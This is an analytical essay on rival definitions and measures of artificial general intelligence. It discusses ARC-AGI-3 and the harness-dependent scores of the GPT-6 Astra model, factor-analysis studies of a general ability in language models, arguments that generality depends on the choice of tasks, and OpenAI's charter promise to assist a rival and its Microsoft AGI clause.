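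Google DeepMind's two frameworks compare AI systems with different groups of people, one with a representative sample of adults and the other with skilled adults. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would be above the median in the first group and below it in the second. Either comparison may be sensible, depending on whether the aim is to compare the system's mind with an ordinary person's or to decide whether a law firm should use it.

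The later framework is also unfinished. In March 2026 there were few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition, and many existing tests were public, so their answers could have been in models' training data. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build better tests.

### Comparing how quickly they learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks all such tests of skill can mislead. Suppose two students get the same mark in a chess exam, one after a thousand hours of coaching and the other after an afternoon. Their skill is the same, but most people would think the second student more intelligent. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how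 different the new tasks are from that experience. A developer can make a system skilled by training it on enough data, but the system may still be slow to learn anything new.

Chollet built a set of puzzles to test this, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A harder version followed in 2025. Chollet also co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can".

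ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can take a handful of actions, and must discover how the game works and how to win. The games leave out words, numbers and familiar symbols to avoid rewarding general knowledge. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished it. The foundation says on this basis that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person may not be able to finish every one.

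The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. If *h* is the number used by a mid-ranked player among the people who completed a level, and *a* is the number used by the AI, the AI's score for that level is roughly (*h*/*a*)². If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. A system beats the benchmark if it matches human efficiency on average, across private games it has never seen.

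When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The same model played the same semi-private set of games for both results, but with a different harness, the software around a model that handles its memory, tools and inputs.

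A language model plays a long game as a series of separate requests, and the harness determines what it receives with each one. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the other harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and software condensed the conversation when it grew long.

Switching from the standard harness to the Provider Adapter changed Astra's score more than changing the reasoning setting did. With the standard harness and maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none", and its best result was 99.9 per cent at a cost of about $19,000.

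The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so 62.7 per cent is the figure to use when comparing Astra with an earlier model or a competitor's. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7. News coverage often used Astra's 99.9 per cent instead, but the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 is still an enormous improvement in two months.

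The higher figure is better for judging what a customer can do with Astra, because any developer can use the features in the adapter. It may also be better for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. This seems reasonable to expect of a very capable system, but the human players never had to play under those conditions.

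A harness can also make a score nearly worthless. In tests before the benchmark's release, a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but left it at zero on another. The researchers had in effect supplied some of the intelligence themselves. Astra's adapter doesn't appear to be like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the adapter changes two settings and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and Astra did well across the whole private set.

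With the adapter and at maximum reasoning, Astra passed by the benchmark's own rule. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Astra was efficient in actions but not in money. Its best run cost roughly $340 per game across the set's 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Whether Astra played "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on which resource one counts. ARC Prize counts actions because they show how much experience a player needed, which is close to what Chollet meant by efficiency.

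Other models caught up quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and nearly 100 per cent for GPT-6 in early September. By mid-November, models from Anthropic and Google had scored between 97 and 99 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100. Part of the rise comes from the change of harness rather than from the models. Not every developer shared in it, since Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4 per cent in October. But within eight months of its release, the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models.

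### The same model under the other definitions

Evidence about Astra's ability to do paid work is more mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7. On AutomationBench, one of its measures of professional work, Astra scored 41.4 per cent and Sol 18.1. Astra scored 95.9 per cent on a test of computer-aided design but only 40.9 per cent on OpenAI's internal data science tasks.

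None of this shows whether Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because OpenAI's tables compare it with other AI models, not human workers. A score of 41 per cent might be very poor or better than most professionals would achieve, depending on how hard the tasks are. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also notes that OpenAI left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch.

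Independent tests of Astra gave mixed results. According to The Next Web, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra improved on its predecessor by about 80 Elo points in long knowledge-work projects but fell by about the same amount on a benchmark weighted by economic value. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and an 80-point lead means winning about 61 per cent of them. Artificial Analysis gave both models the same overall score. A test of learning can therefore show a very large improvement in the same month that a broad index shows hardly any.

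Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not Astra. Astra would presumably get full marks for mathematics, since it solved nearly 98 per cent of a set of research-level problems. Its long-term memory is harder to judge because, in OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep notes and search its earlier conversations. An assessor would have to decide whether looking something up this way counts as remembering it.

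Burnell and colleagues face the same difficulty. They propose testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the tools from the model. But they admit that this is rather like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system answers a history question by searching the internet, the test no longer measures its memory. Their partial solution is to give human participants the same tools.

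Even a generous assessor would probably not give Astra full marks on all ten of Hendrycks' abilities. One of these abilities includes not making things up, and Astra still had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor.

Astra's place on the grid of levels is a matter of opinion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AGI, uses the Competent level as its standard, and in June it judged that current models were superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Three months later, someone impressed by Astra's mathematics and its success with unfamiliar games might have rated it Competent, while someone who had seen it struggle with data science might not have.

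| Definition | People for comparison | Pass mark | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People who do paid work | Better at most of it | Unknown, for want of comparisons with workers |
| Morris and colleagues (Competent level) | Adults with the relevant skill | At least the median on most cognitive tasks | A matter of judgement, for want of standard tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Full marks in ten abilities | Probably a fail |
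| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a high-school education | None | No complete profile without the missing tests |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Members of the public who finished the level | Human efficiency in new games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

### The verdicts of September 2026

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era before the missing measurements were available, without claiming that Astra had met the charter's definition. According to Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing and suggested that future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. In remarks reported by Fortune, he said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had come in bits and pieces. He considered it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI.

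Days earlier, Sam Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and, as quoted in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), "like an irrelevant marketing term". This doesn't strictly contradict his forecast of an internal AGI by the end of the year, since he can use a term he thinks is badly defined. But a reader would have learned little from OpenAI's two most senior executives about whether the company believed it had built AGI.

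ARC Prize had the clearest definition and the most favourable result, but it declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world situations. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Accusing ARC Prize of moving the goalposts would be only partly fair, even though it is already planning a harder benchmark. Its definition of AGI refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, and learning 55 small video games is a tiny sample of those. The games can therefore show that a system is not AGI by this definition, but never that it is. ARC Prize says openly that it measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and that it has to design new tests as the gap changes. This is a good way to guide research,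 but it can't establish when AGI has arrived.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026), a researcher in business administration, sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they measure: success at tasks, economic substitution, position on a grid of capabilities, a psychometric profile, or learning efficiency. A sixth group deliberately sets no threshold. The study then considers how well a representative definition from each family would work for settling public disputes about whether AGI has arrived.

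Each representative definition is rated high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it has a test whose result competent people would agree on, whether it requires breadth, whether it says if the system must act autonomously, whether it specifies the people or other standard for comparison, and whether its rule keeps the same meaning over time. The psychometric and learning definitions rate best, with three highs and two partials each. OpenAI's charter is partial on all five. The family based on success at tasks has one partial and four lows, mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks.

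Aguilera Briones then applied each family of definitions to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the task-based family could support the claim. The grid, the psychometric definition and the learning definition did not, and the economic definition gave no clear answer without evidence about jobs.

The claim and the psychometric definition both compare the system with "a well-educated adult", yet they lead to opposite conclusions. The claim requires the system to beat the adult at many tasks that somebody has picked, while the psychometric definition requires it to equal the adult in all ten abilities, including the ones it is worst at. Two people could therefore agree on the comparison group and on every test result, and still disagree about whether the system is AGI.

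The scores deserve less weight. One person chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the criteria and awarded the marks, and nobody else has checked whether they would award the same marks. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls the exercise a demonstration, not a validation. The claim is also a composite that no named person made. So is the definition that represents the task-based family, and a critic could reasonably suspect that the low marks follow from how it was put together. The criteria also suit only one purpose, and someone who wanted a definition for forecasting or early warning of danger might rank the families differently.

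Some of the evidence was already weak and is now out of date. The study argued that AI fell short on learning because the top score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition was 24 per cent, but the winning entry spent only about 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31 per cent without help and 54 per cent with a harness, at $31 per puzzle. By September 2026 Astra had scored 95 per cent. The learning definition might now give a different verdict on the claim, although the general point that the families can disagree would still hold.

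### Why the definitions seemed to agree before

Twenty years ago, hardly anyone argued about whether a particular system was AGI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains this by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas, such as doing most jobs, learning as fast as a person, or having a mind like ours. From far away, one can point at the whole cloud and be understood. At that time, the term was useful for contrasting a hypothetical general system with the narrow programs that existed, such as spam filters.

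Toner also observes that AI has improved unevenly, so a system may satisfy one definition of AGI years before another. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then to a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. In Toner's view, today's systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

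Toner concludes that it is time to stop using the term, since one person may use it for a model that already exists and another for an AI that could run civilisation without us. But the same explanation counts against the stronger criticism that AGI never meant anything, because a concept can be clear enough to set a direction and still too vague to determine when one has arrived. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London doesn't need to know whether London begins at the motorway around it or at Charing Cross until the last twenty miles, and even then has no reason to conclude that there was no destination.

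This defence works only if progress towards meeting one definition of AGI was usually progress towards meeting the others. That is plausible for the early 2000s, when a machine that could do most office jobs would have needed better memory, reasoning and learning than any program had. It is less obvious now, when a model can improve greatly at learning new games while getting worse on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks.

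The first of the four questions for deciding whether to drop a term was whether its senses give different answers about the cases at hand. For leading AI systems they do, and GPT-4 is the clearest example because several people judged models of its generation. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that such models were already AGI because generality was what mattered. Morris and colleagues put them at Emerging, the lowest level of AI on the grid. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27 per cent.

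Some of the disagreement about Astra comes from missing evidence, and a thorough comparison with human workers would reduce it. But that comparison would not settle whether a system's work, memory or speed of learning should matter most. By contrast, the spam filters and chess programs of 2005 were not AGI under any of these definitions.

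## Is there one general ability on which a line could be drawn?

The choice between rival definitions of AGI would matter much less if all of an AI system's abilities rose and fell together, because people could agree on one level of overall ability and call it AGI. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether this is true of human abilities. Since 2023, researchers have tried the psychologists' methods on language models.

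### How one number can summarise many tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained this pattern. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his idea, models the correlations between tests as the result of a few hidden quantities, called factors. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between test-takers.

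Researchers usually report how much of the variance a factor explains. Suppose a hundred models sit five exams, and someone replaces each model's five marks with one number. If those numbers can be used to reconstruct nearly all the differences between the models' marks, they explain nearly all the variance. When every pair of exams has the same correlation *r*, the best single number for *k* exams explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. Even five uncorrelated exams give 20 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60 per cent with five exams but only 51 per cent with 39, so a high percentage means less when it comes from only a few tests.

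### The first studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82 per cent of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the same training can improve one ability and impair another. The statistical fit was poor with so few models, but a second method sorted the tasks into similar groups.

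A larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found one dominant factor instead of three. Across 591 models, this general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in studies of people. Ilić and Gignac declined to call it artificial general intelligence because they would expect true AGI to be evident on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

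They had also tried to sort the tests into the abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten. No version of that scheme fitted the data acceptably, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. Machine abilities may not divide where human abilities do, so a profile based on human psychology could group together abilities that are separate in a machine.

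Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more interested in prediction. Kearns reports that they used the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks, and that the first component explained about 80 per cent of the variance and the first three nearly 97. From these few components they could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only simpler, non-agentic tests. So components like these can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what they measure.

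These studies may not actually disagree about the number of factors. The three factors found in 2023 correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could underlie all three. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a different way of profiling AI abilities, attributes the conflicting results to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can find only the abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people.

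### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put all models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It addresses a practical problem. Benchmarks quickly become too easy to separate the best models, and no single one is suitable for both a model from 2019 and a model from 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, with the formula

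score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 2, GPT-4 should score 50 per cent and GPT-5 about 89 per cent.

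The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI rescales the results for publication so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and no point on the scale represents the human level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks. A time horizon is easier to interpret. A horizon of four hours means that a model can complete, at a given success rate, tasks that take people four hours. The two measures are correlated. When Epoch launched its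 index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

A regulator could draw a line at 160 points, but it would be awkward to enforce. Epoch fits all the data at once, so a model's score may shift slightly when Epoch adds new test results for other models. A model just below the line could move above it without its developer having changed it.

### How much of the factor is age and size?

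Scores on different kinds of benchmark correlate almost as strongly as scores on similar ones. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The gap should be much wider if mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities.

But models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI itself warns, and this raises the correlations between scores on different tasks. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation would mostly disappear.

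Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the pattern comes from models' steady improvement over time. Among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. After he removed that trend, it still explained 77 per cent. The general factor among models therefore remains after a correction that would remove most of it among schoolchildren.

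Krakauer also argues that the factor has been weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a decline, and Krakauer calls the result provisional.

Another piece of his evidence is weaker than it appears. After removing the general factor, he found an average correlation of −0.24 between what remained of the five benchmark scores, which he reads as a sign of specialisation beneath the factor. But the five benchmarks count almost equally in his general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. What remains for each model must then add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation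 of −0.25 whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though it may be informative to see which pairs of tests still correlate positively.

Size could also explain why scores on different tasks correlate, since models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) tend to be better at nearly everything. In Kearns's data from 19 varied reasoning and language tasks, controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance explained by all his factors together. Size accounted for a little under half of the differences between models on that factor, so the factor only partly reflects size.

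Kearns then rescaled the scores, accounted for size, and found two large factors of 41 and 36 per cent instead of one. He presents this as removing a factor that stood in for size. However, rescaling the scores without accounting for size gave almost the same two factors. The split therefore seems to have come from a technical choice about how to treat scores close to 0 and 100 per cent, which is a reason not to put much faith in any particular count of factors.

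The largest of the recent studies supports a position in between. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using scores from more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure in which each score reflects a general ability plus something specific to the benchmark. The general ability rose reliably with model size, but the separate skill of following precise instructions did not, and depended on how developers had trained the model.

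Of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent, only one stayed there when Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, although about 90 per cent stayed in the top tenth. A general score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but be a poor guide to which of the strongest has crossed a line first.

### What a strong factor leaves out

Factor analysis works on the differences between test-takers, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for long-term memory storage, the test doesn't correlate with any other test, and the general factor is the same with or without it. A model could have the highest score on that factor and still remember nothing from the day before. There is evidence of such a weakness in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which reported in July that AI systems struggled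 to learn from experience on EBR-bench, a new test built around a complex board game.

Comparing models with people causes a related difficulty. Under the index's formula, whoever has the higher *C* should do better on every benchmark. But many people find visual puzzles easy and would score little better than chance on graduate-level chemistry questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. No single value of *C* for the person can produce both results. The index may therefore rank models well against one another and still have no sensible place for the human level, where a line for AGI would have to go.

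Models from different companies also have different strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on an image benchmark, whereas Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They say that a single number does not cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity.

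Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern with principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance across a dozen or more varied benchmarks. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Scores on it rose with skill at acting as an agent and fell with skill at vision and advanced mathematics. This profile matches what outsiders believe about Anthropic's priorities, so it may result from a deliberate choice.

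The essay then describes two possible worlds that would explain why one component is so strong. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that one ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Krakauer describes a similar distinction that psychologists draw between *g* as a statistical pattern and *g* as something in the mind that causes the pattern.

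There is evidence for each. Early large language models, trained to predict text from the web, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, which favours the deep world. Claude's uneven abilities slightly favour the contingent world, as does the amount developers spend on training data for particular industries.

Anyone using a general score as a warning needs to know why different abilities improve together. If they share a deep underlying cause, a model that crosses the line has probably also become better at things nobody tested. If they improve together because developers have been working on all of them at once, the score is reliable only as long as developers continue to do so. A developer that concentrated its resources on one field could build a system that was formidable there but unremarkable overall. Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores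 despite being very capable in their own domain.

Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model that scores 160 overall. Separate indexes describe a model with uneven abilities better than one number does, but they give up the single scale on which a line could be drawn.

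### Mean or minimum?

Even someone with perfect measurements of every ability would have to decide how to combine them. Imagine two systems scored out of 100 on five abilities. System A scores 90 on four and 20 on the fifth, while System B scores 76 on all five. Both have an average score of 76.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 75 | Pass (76) | Pass (76) |
| Minimum of at least 70 | Fail (20) | Pass (76) |
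| Maximum of at least 85 | Pass (90) | Fail (76) |

The rules suit different purposes, so further testing wouldn't show which is correct. If the fifth ability is long-term memory and an employer wants to hand over a whole job, the minimum makes sense, since an accountant who forgets every client overnight can't run the accounts. An economist estimating how much work AI could take over might prefer the mean, because a firm can give system A the four kinds of task it does well and leave the fifth to a person.

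The maximum suits someone who worries about misuse. A criminal who wants help breaking into a bank's computers needs a system that is excellent at hacking, and won't care if it is bad at unrelated tasks. By this rule the uneven system qualifies and system B doesn't, even though most people would call system B the more general of the two.

A compromise such as the geometric mean gives system A about 67, but choosing it also involves a judgement about how much one weakness should count. Factor analysis doesn't remove the need for that judgement. It gives more weight to tests whose scores correlate with the others, but a test of whether an AI obeys an order to stop might deserve a great deal of weight even if its scores correlate with no others.

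Whether a system passes can also depend on how the average is weighted. If the fifth ability counts for a share *w* of the total and the other four divide the rest, system A scores 90 − 70*w*. It passes a threshold of 75 when *w* is 20 per cent, as in the table, but fails when *w* is 22 per cent. System B scores 76 whatever the weights are.

### Is generality relative to the choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this dependence on weights into a formal argument. He treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a set of tasks, a probability distribution that gives the frequency of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. The system must then satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth, which requires that

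P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random from the distribution. Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the tolerated rate of failure. If δ is 5 per cent, the system must pass at least 95 per cent of the tasks it meets, in the proportions in which it meets them.

Majumdar's central theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof considers one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system would pass if the world consisted only of the first task and fail if it consisted only of the second. Majumdar concludes that a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it names a distribution, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they name one too.

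The theorem is correct, but it applies to nearly every kind of competence. A driver who passes a test in a quiet Scottish town might fail one in the centre of Naples, so whether someone "can drive" depends on the distribution of roads. Licensing authorities therefore choose a set of roads and manoeuvres to test. Majumdar allows the same for AGI, since under his corollary a coherent claim must either specify a distribution or confine itself to a restricted group of distributions. A practical threshold with a published list of tasks and weights meets this condition by specifying a distribution.

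He also argues that any AGI verdict is fragile, because an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can overturn it. His proof doesn't establish this. It raises the system's failure rate above the tolerated rate, δ, by adding a task the system fails, but the share it adds has to be larger than δ. If δ is 5 per cent and the system fails 1 per cent of the time, a shift of less than four percentage points can't make it fail the condition. Only a system whose failure rate is already close to δ is as fragile as he says, like system A when its weakest ability counted for 20 per cent.

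Another of his theorems shows that the lowest average score a system can get, under any weighting of a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers that no standard based on average performance can be independent of the distribution. But system B meets such a standard, since it averages 76 under every weighting. For a fixed list of tasks, a rule about the minimum score doesn't depend on the weights. His better objection is that it still depends on the list, because anyone can add a task that the system can't do.

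Finally, he argues that no algorithm can inspect an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, a classic result about the behaviour of programs. The same theorem rules out a perfect checker for whether a program sorts lists correctly, but programmers still test their sorting programs and rely on them. A regulator who accepts a small, known rate of error needs a good sample of tasks rather than a proof.

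The argument therefore rules out only an absolute line between general and non-general systems, one that would hold whatever tasks people cared about. Forecasts about AGI that don't specify the tasks can still be meaningful if the answer would be the same for every list of tasks that anyone seriously proposes.

The remaining problem is who should choose the tasks and their weights, since that choice largely decides which systems cross the line. A developer, a customer and a safety regulator have reasons to choose differently. The right choice also changes as people find new uses for AI. A list that represented office work well in 2023, when models mostly answered questions, would have left out much of what people now ask agents to do.

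## What happened when AGI was written into a charter and a contract?

OpenAI promised in its charter to help a rival that was about to build AGI, and it agreed with Microsoft that some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI built AGI. Both arrangements required someone to judge whether AGI had arrived or was close.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its charter in April 2018. Worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested as a typical trigger that the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

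The reasoning is sound but limited. If two laboratories are equally advanced, each has a reason to skip a month of testing. If one drops out, the other can take that month without falling behind. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build AGI that benefits everyone, so helping a rival would not be a failure by its own standards.

If one of OpenAI's directors proposed keeping the promise, the board would first have to agree on what the rival was close to building. The charter gives no test for its standard of "most economically valuable work", and the board would have to apply that standard to a system that did not exist yet. A director who thought excellent office software would qualify might put the rival's chances of building AGI at 90 per cent, while another who thought the system must also be able to nurse patients and mend pipes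 might say 5 per cent, even if they agreed about everything happening in the rival's laboratory.

The suggested odds are also ambiguous, because "success" could mean building AGI or building it first. Suppose OpenAI and the rival are evenly matched, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the better-than-even condition if success means building AGI, but not if it means building it first. There is a 24 per cent chance that only the rival builds AGI and a 36 per cent chance that both do, in which case the rival is first half the time. Its chance of being first is therefore 24 + 18 = 42 per cent.

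The board would also have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. Companies seldom think their main competitor has better values than they do, and OpenAI named no outside judge. If several rivals qualified, the board would have to choose between them. It would also have to negotiate what "assisting" meant, which could range from lending a few safety researchers to handing over its data centres. Even if every condition were met, the board could say the case was not typical, because OpenAI had written only that a typical condition "might be" better-than-even odds.

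### Could anyone enforce it?

A rival could not easily enforce the charter's promise of help in court, because the charter is a public statement of principles and the rival gave nothing in return for it. A claim based on the duties of OpenAI's directors would be more promising. When OpenAI set up a commercial arm in 2019, it made advancing the charter's aims that company's primary fiduciary obligation, a legal duty to put those aims ahead of other interests. It also had investors and employees sign agreements to that effect. But a duty to advance the charter's aims is looser than a duty to keep every promise in it, and directors could have argued that continuing to compete served those aims better.

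In October 2025 OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained commitments in return for not opposing it. The commitments include using the charter's principles to carry out the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the charter, which it describes as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission".

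Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, reads these agreements as requiring the company to adopt the charter. That is plausible, but a commitment to use a set of principles does not settle how much weight each sentence carries. A rival laboratory would still have no obvious way to enforce the promise. The parties to the California agreement are OpenAI and the attorney general, who can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

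Another commitment could matter more than the charter's wording. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If keeping the promise counts as a safety issue, directors could not refuse to keep it merely because doing so would wipe out the value of the company's shares. OpenAI put the promise under the heading "Long-term safety", which supports this reading. But as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

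Most of the people who would vote on whether OpenAI should stop competing also oversee the business that would have to stop. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit foundation appoints the commercial company's directors and can replace them. Almost all of the foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. The exception at first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and a second director was to serve only on the foundation's board within a year.

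In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise it had made more than eight years earlier, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

### Microsoft's licence to "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was a legal contract. In July 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company to get it. It announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

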